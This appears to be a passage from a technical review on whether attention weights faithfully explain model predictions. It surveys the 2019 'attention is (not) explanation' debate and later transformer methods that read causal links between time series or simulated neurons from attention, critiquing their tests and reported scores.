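Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention explains an output, its weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the output. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Their first measure was the gradient, the change in the output per small change in a word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. Their second was leave-one-out, the change in the output when they deleted the word. They compared each measure's ranking of the words with the ranking by attention, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the average tau for each measure. The last column is for a simpler encoder that processes each word separately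 from its neighbours.

| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroup posts, baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital summaries, acute anaemia | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

With the BiLSTM, attention weights agreed only weakly with the gradient and leave-one-out measures. On most tasks, those two measures agreed better with each other than with attention. Agreement was much stronger when the simple encoder was used with the same kind of attention layer, which suggests that much of the problem came from the encoder. A BiLSTM spreads information about one word over many hidden states, but the heat map assigns each state's weight to a single word.

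To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states and replaced the weights. They shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and found that the median change in the output was often small, even when one word had held a large weight. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping a classifier's output within 0.01 of its original value. For one negative review, the output stayed at 0.01 when most of the attention moved from "waste" to "was". Diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes was an exception. A few words identify the positive cases, and moving attention away from them changed the output.

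Jain and Wallace conceded that gradients are not the ground truth and that many irrelevant words might lower tau. They also accepted that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the altered weights, and that one output may have several valid explanations.

### Erasing the most-attended items

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding test. They asked only whether attention correctly ranks the importance of the hidden states it receives, regardless of which words those states reflect. They set one state's weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their classifiers sorted documents into five or ten classes, and the main classifiers applied the final attention layer to whole sentences.

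Erasing the most-attended sentence changed the predicted class in only about 9 to 14 per cent of documents, depending on the data set. On questions from Yahoo Answers the figure was 9.2 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for a sentence chosen at random, so the largest weight carries some information about importance. The class usually stayed the same partly because documents repeat information. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

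Serrano and Smith then erased states in ranked order, starting from the top, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. Ranking by attention usually needed fewer than a random order, but often more than ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight. In ten of the 16 models with encoders that they tested, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than the attention ranking on more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did.

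The results of this test also depended on how widely the encoder mixed words. When it mixed only neighbouring words, the models that applied attention directly to words changed their predicted class after far fewer erasures than with a recurrent encoder. Without an encoder, they needed even fewer, and attention ranked the words about as well as the gradient did, or better. Two different tests therefore support the conclusion that attention weights are more trustworthy when each weighted item contains information from only one input.

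Serrano and Smith acknowledged that they tested only text classification and only the final attention layer. They did not test transformer self-attention, in which every position attends to every other.

### The reply, and two meanings of explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected mainly to how Jain and Wallace had altered the weights. Training fits the attention layer together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace had detached the weights and chosen new ones separately for each text. They had not shown that any single trained network would produce all of these weights. An average film review in the data has 179 words and the output is one number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings give the same result. Jain and Wallace also had not measured how much attention varies between ordinary training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter added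 that attention may provide *an* explanation, even if it is not the only one.

"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests. One was to retrain the network with all the attention weights fixed at the same value. On news topics, F1 barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960. The network hardly needs attention for that task, so altered weights there prove little. On diabetes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test was to retrain from eight different random starts. For diabetes notes without the diagnosis, the weights varied so much between runs that Jain and Wallace's altered weights looked less remarkable.

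The most demanding test was to train a whole second network, a, to imitate the outputs of the original network, b, with attention as different as possible. For each text the loss was

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b).$$

TVD measures the distance between the two outputs, and KL measures the divergence between the two sets of weights. A larger λ puts more emphasis on making the attention different. Training a network this way answers the objection about detached weights, because one attention layer has to produce the alternative weights for every text. On film reviews, one network trained this way scored an F1 of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with clearly different attention. The average divergence between their weights was 0.405, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69.

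Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the alternative weights were as useful as the originals. They trained a simple classifier that processes each word separately and gave it fixed weights from various sources. Its F1 scores were as follows.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews, single sentences | Film reviews, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
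| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained imitator | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped more than equal weights on every task, and the imitator's weights did worse than the originals on every task except anaemia. The original attention weights were evidently higher on informative words. This shows that those words help predict the labels, but not that the original BiLSTM relied on them, because an informative word can have a high weight even if the rest of the network doesn't use it.

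The two sides ended up closer than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter were convinced by the evidence that attention and gradients agree only weakly. They also accepted that the imitators are a reason for caution for anyone who wants attention to give the one true account of how a network links inputs to outputs. Their remaining defence distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones, which make sense to a person. A heat map that highlights "waste" in a hostile review is plausible whether or not the network used the word. Plausibility may be enough for some users, but a causal read-out needs to be faithful, and an unfaithful graph can go unnoticed if it matches an expert's expectations.

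### The case for input attribution

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, questioned why anyone should use attention to explain a network's output. They observed that most authors in the dispute wanted to know which inputs mattered to a prediction, and that the implied user was a developer who needs a faithful answer. Input-attribution methods, which they call saliency methods, are designed to answer that question. These methods follow the whole computation from input to output, while an attention weight describes only one step, and the items it weights may already combine information from several inputs. Many saliency methods also take little compute, needing only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

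Some of these methods use gradients, some propagate relevance backwards, and some remove an input and measure the effect. They also measure slightly different things. Suppose a network forecasts the upstream level in the valley as exactly the rainfall of two hours earlier, measured as a departure from its average. The gradient is 1 in every hour. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 3 when rainfall is 3 units above average and 0 when it is average. The gradient measures sensitivity, or how far the forecast would move if the rain changed, while the product measures how much the rain contributed to each forecast. An arrow in a causal graph is closer to sensitivity, because the arrow has to hold even when rainfall is average.

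Bastings and Filippova acknowledged weaknesses in the attribution methods they favoured. Removing an input, like shuffling one, can create data unlike anything in training. Some attribution methods have proved unreliable, and one score per input leaves out how the inputs interact. They also thought the role of attention inside a network was worth studying, and noted that results from single-text classifiers may not generalise. In machine translation, for example, making the attention weights equal substantially reduces performance.

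### How weights and dependence come apart

Part of the reason is that an item's contribution depends on the length of its value vector as well as its attention weight. An item with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while an item with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 20 contributes one of length 2, more than twenty times as long. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) uses the second pair of numbers to warn against interpreting weights alone.

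A large attention weight can contribute little to a network's output if the value vector it multiplies is short. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern in BERT, an early transformer language model. BERT gives large weights to a marker that separates passages of text, which had puzzled earlier researchers. The larger the weight on the marker, the shorter its value vector tended to be (rank correlation −0.69), so the marker contributed little. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector corrects for this within one layer. The product still does not measure how much the output depends on the input, because a long vector that never changes adds a constant and carries no information about the input.

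Different attention weights can also give exactly the same weighted sum. For three items with values 1, 2 and 3, weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. In the 2019 framework, rescaled kernels could compensate for a change in attention, but here the weights are not unique even when the values stay fixed. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved the general case. If the number of items exceeds the number of entries in a value vector by more than one, infinitely many sets of positive weights generally produce the same output. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries. A forecaster with value vectors of that size and one item per series and hour would pass the limit with three series and a 22-hour window, which give 66 items. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too, because the proof does not show that the network's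 own queries and keys could produce the alternative weights.

In a network with more than one layer, the later layers assign weights to positions that already mix several inputs. For example, after the first layer, the position for the downstream gauge might hold 0.3 of its own value and 0.7 of the rainfall, while the position for rainfall is unchanged. If the second layer then gives weights of 0.9 to the downstream position and 0.1 to the rainfall position, a heat map of that layer shows 0.9 for the downstream gauge, but the rainfall's actual share is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.73 and the gauge's is 0.27. Real mixing is usually less extreme. Brunner and colleagues found that the word at a position typically remains the largest single contributor to it, though its share shrinks in deeper layers.

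Residual connections let information bypass attention. If the attention part of a layer's output has length 1 and the residual part has length 4, content from other positions makes up a fifth of the total, however large the attention weights are. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) measured this share in BERT. Judged by attention weights alone, 97.1 per cent of each position's new content came from other positions. The figure fell to 18.8 per cent when the measurement also included vector lengths, residual connections and the rescaling that follows them.

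### What carries over to time series

These mechanisms depend on the architecture, so they apply equally to a transformer that forecasts rivers. Mixing also affects forecasters. Wang and colleagues found that attention identified causes far more accurately in one-layer forecasters than in deep ones. The tests need more care with correlated series, because many of the series can substitute for one another.

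Suppose two adjacent rain gauges both read 4. Each has a weight of 0.45, and a third input with the value 0 has the remaining 0.1, so the output is 3.6. If an analyst erases one gauge and rescales the weights, the other gauge's weight rises to 0.82 and the output falls by only 9 per cent, to 3.27, although the erased gauge had supplied half of the total. Erasing both gauges reduces the output to zero. Moving attention from one gauge to the other would not change the output. Neither the small fall nor the unchanged output would show that the network ignores rain. Neighbouring hours of a slowly changing record can substitute for each other in the same way, so delays inferred from attention are also uncertain.

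A forecasting model predicts values rather than classes, so the analyst has to measure the change in error instead of checking whether the predicted class flips. In *CVTA*, Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) did this for a model that forecasts intensive-care measurements, following Serrano and Smith's method. Erasing the three most-attended variables raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, while erasing the three least-attended ones changed it by about 0.00001. For blood oxygen saturation, the error rose from 0.0015 to 0.1996, and for heart rate from 0.0013 to 0.0035.

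Joshi and Hauskrecht conclude that the weights are faithful. The network's design makes this more likely, because attention applies directly to the variables, each with its own embedding, and no earlier layer mixes them. But their test is easy to pass, since erasing weights close to zero can hardly change the output. They also did not compare attention with a rival ranking such as the gradient, the comparison in which attention fell short in 2019.

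Joshi and Hauskrecht's network also bypasses attention by adding the last observed value of the target directly to the forecast. In one case it forecast a patient's blood lactate as 21.33, of which 16.96 was the last reading and 4.37 came through attention. The largest attention weight, 0.22, was on bicarbonate, and they give a sound physiological reason for each of the top eight variables. This makes the explanation plausible, but the weights do not account for the last reading, which made up most of the forecast.

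Other recent work is mostly sceptical. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* that the built-in explanations of existing interpretable forecasters have poor faithfulness. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied language models told not to use a particular word. Attention to the forbidden word averaged 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it, so the weights did not distinguish the two outcomes.

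In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention weights on punctuation and short grammatical words by 16 to 24 per cent in four working language models. Two models behaved as before, one showed early signs of harm, and in the fourth, gains and losses roughly cancelled. They conclude that average attention describes a model's processing but does not control it. Their evidence is limited because the weights were small even after the increase, rising in one model from 0.0113 to 0.0131. They also confirmed the increase only at a distance of five tokens, but measured behaviour at 40 to 90.

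*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that no input attribution method can faithfully describe a time-series model as a whole with one score per input. It proposes judging explanations as graphs of dependence, which it connects to Granger causality.

Researchers who simulate time series know the true causal graph and can score attention weights against it, whereas text researchers had no true list of the words that make a review negative. The graph can also help to check faithfulness, provided that the network forecasts nearly as well as the true equations allow and no series can replace another. With all three records in the valley, a forecast of the upstream level needs the rainfall from two hours earlier to reach the minimum error of 1.0. A network that reaches that error must therefore be using the rainfall, and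 attention weights that leave it out are unfaithful. Without the rain gauge, researchers cannot use the graph to check faithfulness, because faithful weights would point to the downstream level and score as an error.

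## Studies that read attention weights directly as causal links

Simulated brains suit this kind of scoring and provide the best evidence for reading causes from attention. In *Attention for Causal Relationship Discovery from Biological Neural Dynamics*, Lu, Tabassum and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to forecast the activity of simulated neurons and compared its attention weights with the neurons' connections.

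### A forecaster for simulated neurons

Lu and colleagues used the Izhikevich model, which describes each neuron with two equations, one for the voltage across its membrane and one for its recovery after firing. When the voltage reaches 30 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. At the next time step, one millisecond later, every neuron it connects to receives an extra input of 5 units if the connection is excitatory, or −5 if it is inhibitory. Every neuron also receives random input, averaging 5 units, which keeps the network active.

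They generated 160 random networks of 5, 10, 20 or 40 neurons and ran each for 5,000 steps. The probability of a connection between any two neurons ranged from 0.2 to 0.8.

Their transformer, Causalformer, is unrelated to the CausalFormer of 2024. It forecasts every neuron's next voltage from a history of ten steps, treating each neuron at each step as a separate item. An encoder processes the histories, with each neuron attending only to its own past. A decoder then makes the forecasts by cross-attention. Its keys and values come from the encoded histories. Its queries come from placeholders that contain zeros instead of the unknown future values and identify only the neuron and time step to forecast. One neuron's past can therefore affect another neuron's forecast only through the cross-attention weights. The encoder and decoder have one layer each, which avoids the mixing that makes attention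 hard to interpret in deeper networks.

Lu and colleagues scored each possible connection from neuron i to neuron j by adding up the attention weights on all ten steps of i's history, across all heads, when forecasting j. They averaged these totals over the test data and over ten transformers trained from different random starts, then measured the accuracy of the resulting scores by AUROC.

Lu and colleagues compared these scores with those of MVGC, a standard software package for multivariate Granger analysis with linear autoregressions. The two methods did about equally well on networks of 5 and 10 neurons, but attention did clearly better on networks of 20 and 40. The paper shows the scores only as plots.

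This result is evidence that attention weights can rank true connections above absent ones. But the comparison changes both the forecaster and the read-out. Lu and colleagues suspect that larger networks behave less linearly, which would favour any nonlinear forecaster, whatever its read-out. A permutation test on the same trained transformers would have shown how well attention reflected the inputs they relied on, but the paper does not report one.

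Lu and colleagues averaged the cross-attention over ten transformers because it usually differed between random starts, and they say that its identifiability needs closer study. The transformers may have relied on different neurons, or on the same neurons with different weights. The average cannot show which, and a graph from a single trained network would be less reliable.

Lu and colleagues' AUROC calculation makes small networks look easier than they are. They set each neuron's score with itself to zero, which matches the true wiring because no neuron connects to itself. If these entries count towards AUROC, as the description implies, they are correct whatever the method infers. A five-neuron network with a connection probability of 0.8 has on average 16 true connections and 4 absent ones, plus the 5 zeroed entries, so ranking the other entries at random would give an AUROC of about 0.78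 instead of 0.5. With 40 neurons, it would give 0.56. The same adjustment applies to MVGC, so the comparison between the methods still holds.

The read-out does not show the delay between cause and effect, because it sums the weights over all ten time steps. Every true delay in the simulation was one step. Longer delays may be harder to recover, since Wang and colleagues found that their forecasting transformer favoured the most recent steps even when the true causes were further back.

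Lu and colleagues list several other limits of their study. They used continuous voltages, but many real recordings contain only neurons' firing times. The connections between neurons in their data stayed fixed, while those in a living brain change with activity. They also had data from every neuron, and they warn that when relevant variables are missing, a good predictor may not be a cause.

### Attention over time steps, then over variables

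*Transformers with Sparse Attention for Granger Causality* (Mahesh, Vashisht and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) aims to handle varying delays between cause and effect. The monsoon, for instance, arrives at a different time each year, so the delay between the rain and its effect on crops varies too. A linear model with one coefficient per lag cannot represent such delays well.

The Sparse Attention Transformer starts with a window of 20 time steps. The first attention layer treats each time step as one item and computes how much weight each step gives to itself and to earlier steps. The method keeps the ten steps that receive the most total weight, then regroups the data so that each item holds one variable's values at those ten steps. A second attention layer forecasts every variable from these items.

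The arrows do not come directly from the attention weights. After training, the method masks one variable in the second layer, lets the softmax redistribute its weight among the others, and makes the forecasts again without retraining. It scores the arrow from i to j by how much the error variance of j rises:

$$\text{score}_{i\to j}=\ln\frac{\sigma^2_{j}\ \text{with } i \text{ masked}}{\sigma^2_{j}\ \text{with all variables}}$$

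If masking rainfall raised the error variance for the upstream gauge from 1 to 5, the score would be ln 5 = 1.61. If masking made no difference, the score would be 0. The method then divides all the scores by the largest one.

The paper presents attention weights as an indicator of causal links, but its method identifies those links with a removal test. Mahesh and colleagues do not report how accurate a graph drawn from the weights would have been. The method also does not give a delay for any particular arrow, because the ten selected steps apply to all variables together.

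The selection of time steps also has an arithmetical bias towards old values. Each step can give weight only to itself and to earlier steps, so the oldest step receives weight from every step and the newest only from itself. With four steps and equal weights, the totals from oldest to newest are 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25, so selecting the top half would keep the two oldest. The longest true delay in the experiments was ten steps, so with equal weights the selection would have kept the values from 11 to 20 steps back and discarded every step at which a cause acted.

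Training may not correct this bias. The published algorithm passes the selected values to the second layer without attention weights, so the forecast error provides no gradient for adjusting the first layer.

Mahesh and colleagues tested the method on 80 simulated linear data sets of 150 time steps each, with 20 data sets for each number of variables. They compared the method with a linear Granger analysis that used the same 20-step window.

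| Variables | AUROC, transformer | AUROC, linear | F1, transformer | F1, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The transformer had a higher AUROC than the linear analysis in all four groups and a higher F1 in three. But the linear analysis was at a severe disadvantage. With a 20-step window, 150 steps of data give 130 forecasts for fitting each equation. Each equation has 120 coefficients when there are six variables and 200 when there are ten, and 130 forecasts can't determine 200 coefficients. A linear model with a shorter window or a penalty on its coefficients would have been a fairer comparison on linear data.

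### Pruned weights and heat maps

*Dynamic Sparse Causal-Attention Temporal Networks for Interpretable Causality Discovery* (Zerkouk, Mihoubi and Chikhaoui, 2025) continues the practice with DyCAST-Net, which combines convolutions with attention over time steps and sets every attention weight below 0.01 to zero. As in the 2019 framework, the candidate causes come from a separate gate, a shuffle test checks them, and the largest kernel weight gives the delay.

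Zerkouk and colleagues report an F1 of 0.91 on the simulated finance data and 0.89 on the simulated brain-imaging data. They do not report scores without the shuffle test, so it is unclear how much of this accuracy came from attention alone. In the 2019 framework, most of the accuracy on finance data depended on that test.

DyCAST-Net's delay score of 0.89 is 1 minus the average error in time steps, so it means an average error of 0.11 steps, not that 89% of the delays were right. Reading delays from kernels is also less secure than it was in 2019. Standard multi-head attention mixes its input channels, and if DyCAST-Net's attention does this between convolutions, a kernel in a later layer no longer belongs to one series.

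Zerkouk and colleagues also display attention as heat maps and report that the bright areas in the brain-imaging map agree with expected connections, but they give no score for this agreement. Their graphs gain arrows as training continues from 100 to 2,000 passes through the data. They interpret this as progressive discovery, but without a score at each stage, the extra arrows could equally be false ones from overfitting.

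*Shylock* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) relies more completely on attention. It is designed for short records and shares kernels between series, so it has fewer parameters than the 2019 framework. It trains one convolutional network per series, collects the networks' attention weights in a matrix, and draws an arrow wherever a weight exceeds a threshold. It does not check the result with a permutation test or any other read-out.

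During training, a penalty discourages loops in the graph. For an attention matrix $A$, the diagonal of $A^k$ is positive wherever a path of k arrows leads from a series back to itself, so the penalty adds up these diagonals for different k. If series 0 has a weight of 0.5 on series 1, and series 1 has a weight of 0.4 on series 0, the loop adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the diagonal of $A^2$ for each series, or 0.4 in total. Removing loops makes the graph simpler but not necessarily more accurate, since two series can influence each other at different delays.

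On the brain-imaging data, Shylock had a precision of 0.91, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.64. A graph with only self-arrows would have very similar scores, with an F1 of about 0.65. The averages alone therefore provide little evidence that Shylock found influences between different brain regions.

Li and colleagues show the attention matrix for six simulated series of 40 steps as a heat map. They interpret one bright cell as an arrow from series 0 to series 1, but list an arrow from 1 to 0 among the key links. A graph without loops cannot contain both arrows. They conclude that the map matches the true graph, but they give no score for this example.

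Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, also use attention to look for potential causal pathways between industrial sensors, but repeat other researchers' warning that learned weights need not match the physical causes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery with Inverted Self-attention for Multivariate Time Series*, treat each series as one item and replace the softmax with sparsemax, which can give weights of exactly zero. For example, sparsemax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of 1, 0 and 0. The method then adds up the weights, keeps the largest totals as candidates and checks these with a permutation test.

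### Inconsistent scores for the same rival

Three of these papers compare their methods with the 2019 framework on simulated brain-imaging data. The framework's F1 score differs so much between papers that the comparisons are hard to trust.

| Source | F1, 2019 framework | F1, new method |
|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues, original paper | 0.60 | – |
| Assaad and colleagues, survey | 0.30 | – |
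| Li and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Zerkouk and colleagues | 0.84 | 0.89 |

Each new method scores 0.05 to 0.07 higher than the framework, but the framework's score ranges from 0.30 to 0.84 across studies. Different choices of data sets and settings probably explain part of this range. Shylock's score of 0.64 is lower than the one Liu and colleagues obtained for the framework.

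### Which conditions the studies tested

The favourable results come from networks with few layers, applied to simulated data that include every important cause. In these networks, each weighted item usually contains information from only one series.

Lu and colleagues consider it essential to keep the neurons' histories separate, but they did not train a version that mixed them. Kodama and Loparo (2025) provide the closest comparison in *Latent Graph Learning in Generative Models of Neural Signals*. They trained Neuroformer, a transformer with attention between neurons throughout its stacked layers, on the firing times of 300 simulated neurons. Its attention had a squared correlation of 0.110 with the true connection strengths, compared with 0.262 for a generalized linear model, a much simpler method.

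Attention weights cannot be negative, so they cannot represent inhibition. This does not explain the poor result, because the figure for attention fell to 0.040 when Kodama and Loparo ignored the signs. Attention did better at showing which neurons receive similar inputs, with 0.536 against 0.481. This helps describe a network, but two neurons with similar inputs need not affect each other. The experiment also used firing times instead of voltages, so mixing may not be the only reason its results differ from those of Lu and colleagues.

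Only Liu and colleagues varied the number of layers. F1 was 0.79 with one attention block, 0.84 with three and 0.83 with four. These scores are for graphs that had already passed the permutation test, so they do not show that the weights themselves stayed accurate. They therefore do not necessarily contradict the 2026 finding that attention is most accurate in one-layer forecasters.

A follow-up to the 2023 neural study tested most of the remaining conditions. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NetFormer*, gave each neuron one item and removed the softmax. Their network forecasts the next activity of all neurons, $x_{k+1}$, from the current activity $x_k$:

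$$\hat x_{k+1}=x_k+A_k x_k$$

The attention matrix $A_k$ changes with recent activity, and its entries can be negative. Each weight multiplies the source neuron's current value directly, so a weight of 0.5 on a value of 4 adds 2 to the forecast. The model has no separate value vector, and no later layer alters the result, so its attention weights are much closer to coefficients than those in an ordinary transformer.

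To study changing connections, Lu, Zhang and colleagues simulated a neuron with 100 inputs whose strengths depended on the timing of firing. Attention could not recover the individual strengths at each moment, but it followed slower trends better, with a median correlation of 0.61 after smoothing.

The NetFormer study trained its model on random subsets of a simulated population of 200 neurons to test the effect of unobserved neurons. The model's estimates of the connections did not get much worse even with half of the neurons missing. Random removal is a fairly mild test, though, because it does not necessarily hide a strong common cause of the remaining neurons. The study still describes unobserved neurons as a major source of confounding for its method.

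They also applied NetFormer to recordings of 2,481 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex. They compared its attention weights with a separate experiment in which researchers made individual neurons fire and measured the responses of others. Unlike the simulations, this experiment provides causal evidence from actual interventions. When averaged by cell type, giving 16 ordered pairs of four types, the attention weights had a correlation of 0.78 with the measured responses. A linear regression had a correlation of −0.40, although it forecast the activity almost as well, explaining 52 per cent of the variance against NetFormer's 55. With only 16 averages, the comparison supports the general pattern of influence between cell types but cannot confirm a connection between any two particular neurons.

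## CausalFormer: tracing relevance through the network

Unlike NetFormer, most transformers process the output of attention further in later layers. *CausalFormer* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls it incomplete to read causes from attention or convolution weights alone. Suppose two attention heads both give rainfall a weight of 0.8 when a network forecasts the upstream level. If the next layer subtracts the second head's output from the first's, the two contributions can cancel, even though the average attention weight on rainfall is still 0.8. Biases also matter, because they add something to the forecast that comes from no input.

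Kong and colleagues therefore keep the later layers and trace each forecast back through them. Their method, CausalFormer, combines a transformer that forecasts the series with a read-out that divides each forecast among the series that contributed to it.

### One kernel for every pair of series

The forecaster receives a window of T time steps for N series. It learns a separate convolution kernel for every ordered pair of series, and each kernel has one weight for each step in the window. The valley's three records would need nine kernels, including one from each record to itself. The kernel from rainfall to the upstream level computes rainfall's contribution to that level at each step, using only the rain that has fallen by then. As in the 2019 framework, a forecast may use the current values of the other series but only past values of the target.

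Attention then sets how much of each contribution enters the forecast:

$$z_{i,t}=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_{ji,t}$$

Here $v_{ji,t}$ is the value of series j at step t after convolution with the kernel for target i, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight of target i on series j. The weight has no time index, so it is the same throughout the window. Several heads compute their own weights and are combined in a learned sum, which then passes through two linear layers, with a nonlinear function between them, before the output layer. The configuration published with the *CausalFormer* code uses one attention layer and a window of 32 steps, of which the network forecasts 31 in one pass.

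Two penalties are meant to keep the graph sparse. One sums the absolute kernel weights, which pushes useless kernels towards zero. The other does the same for a learned mask that multiplies the attention scores before the softmax, but it probably doesn't make anything sparser. A mask entry of zero sets a score to 0, and the softmax still gives that score a positive weight. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, fully masking the first item leaves it a weight of 0.21. Masking an item with a negative score would even increase its weight.

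### Passing relevance backwards

The read-out adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, which researchers introduced in 2015 to explain image classifiers. It starts from the forecast of one series, gives that forecast a relevance of 1, and works back layer by layer. At each layer, a node that has received relevance R passes it on to its inputs in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i=\frac{x_i w_i}{\sum_k x_k w_k+b}\,R$$

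Input $i$ has value $x_i$ and weight $w_i$, and $b$ is the node's bias. For example, a node that forecasts the downstream level from two inputs, with a bias of 1, outputs 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 5.

| Source | Value | Weight | Contribution | Relevance | Relevance × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Upstream level | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Bias | – | – | 1 | 0.2 | – |

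If an input feeds several nodes, its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from each. For a nonlinear layer, the read-out replaces the weight with the partial derivative of the node's output with respect to the input.

In the original technique, the relevance of the inputs adds up to the same total at every layer. Kong and colleagues deliberately break this rule by assigning the bias its own share, so that the read-out does not attribute a constant to the inputs. In the example, leaving the bias out would give shares of 0.75 and 0.25, the same three-to-one ratio as with the bias included. The bias can therefore change the ranking of two series only when they feed several nodes with different biases.

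As a further step, the read-out multiplies each relevance by the absolute gradient (last column of the table), on the grounds that the output is sensitive to inputs with large gradients. It then sets negative results to zero and averages over the attention heads.

Relevance is harder to interpret when the output is a quantity instead of a class. A classifier's output of zero means that the class is absent, so it makes sense to ask what raised the output above zero. But zero is an ordinary value for a river level measured as a departure from its average. If rainfall contributed 3, the upstream level contributed −2.9 and there were no bias, the output would be 0.1, and dividing each contribution by it would give shares of 30 and −29. Kong and colleagues deal with this by concentrating on values above a positive threshold. This keeps the first divisor, the forecast itself, away from zero, but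 the divisors at deeper nodes may still be close to zero.

Setting negative scores to zero causes a different problem. It can disregard a cause that lowers its effect, although Kong and colleagues write that it disregards relations that are not causal. Suppose a node computes a positive river level, and one of its inputs is evaporation, recorded as a positive number with a negative weight. Evaporation's contribution is then always negative, so its score at that node is always zero, however much the forecast depends on it. If evaporation were recorded as a departure from its average, some of its contributions would be positive, and the same influence could get a positive score.

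### From scores to arrows and delays

The trace ends at the attention weights and the kernels, and the attention scores determine the causal arrows. For each target, CausalFormer uses k-means clustering to sort the series into n groups with similar scores, then draws an arrow to the target from every series in the m groups with the highest average scores. If the scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05, keeping the top one of two groups gives two causes, while keeping the top two of three groups gives three. The top group is never empty, so every series gets at least one cause, even if nothing influences it.

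CausalFormer takes each arrow's delay from the scores of its kernel, which has one score per time step. The delay is the position of the largest score.

### How accurate the graphs are

Kong and colleagues tested the method on four small synthetic structures, on Lorenz-96 with ten series, and on the simulated brain-imaging collection from the earlier studies. The first two structures are the fork, in which one series drives two others, and the v-structure, in which two series drive a third. The third is the mediator, which has the same shape as the valley. The fourth is the diamond, in which one series drives two others, which both drive a fourth. Kong and colleagues label the brain data real, but Huang, Yao and Divakaran (2025), in *Transforming Causality*, correctly describe them as simulations.

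CausalFormer was compared with the 2019 framework and four networks without its kind of attention. cMLP and cLSTM are a perceptron and a recurrent network that learn to ignore some of their inputs. DVGNN and CUTS are graph networks, and CUTS also fills in missing measurements. The table gives the mean F1 and its standard deviation.

| Data | cMLP | cLSTM | 2019 framework | DVGNN | CUTS | CausalFormer |
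|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 0.55 ± 0.19 | 0.63 ± 0.13 | 0.68 ± 0.09 | 0.65 ± 0.04 | 0.49 ± 0.20 | 0.68 ± 0.08 |
| Mediator | 0.71 ± 0.14 | 0.59 ± 0.24 | 0.69 ± 0.06 | 0.65 ± 0.05 | 0.52 ± 0.23 | 0.71 ± 0.06 |
| V-structure | 0.73 ± 0.15 | 0.60 ± 0.20 | 0.76 ± 0.09 | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.49 ± 0.15 | 0.77 ± 0.05 |
| Fork | 0.51 ± 0.33 | 0.47 ± 0.32 | 0.73 ± 0.10 | 0.75 ± 0.00 | 0.50 ± 0.19 | 0.79 ± 0.11 |
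| Lorenz-96 | 0.64 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.06 | 0.46 ± 0.05 | 0.48 ± 0.07 | 0.58 ± 0.02 | 0.69 ± 0.06 |
| Brain imaging | 0.58 ± 0.14 | 0.56 ± 0.13 | 0.59 ± 0.12 | 0.56 ± 0.12 | 0.61 ± 0.13 | 0.66 ± 0.09 |

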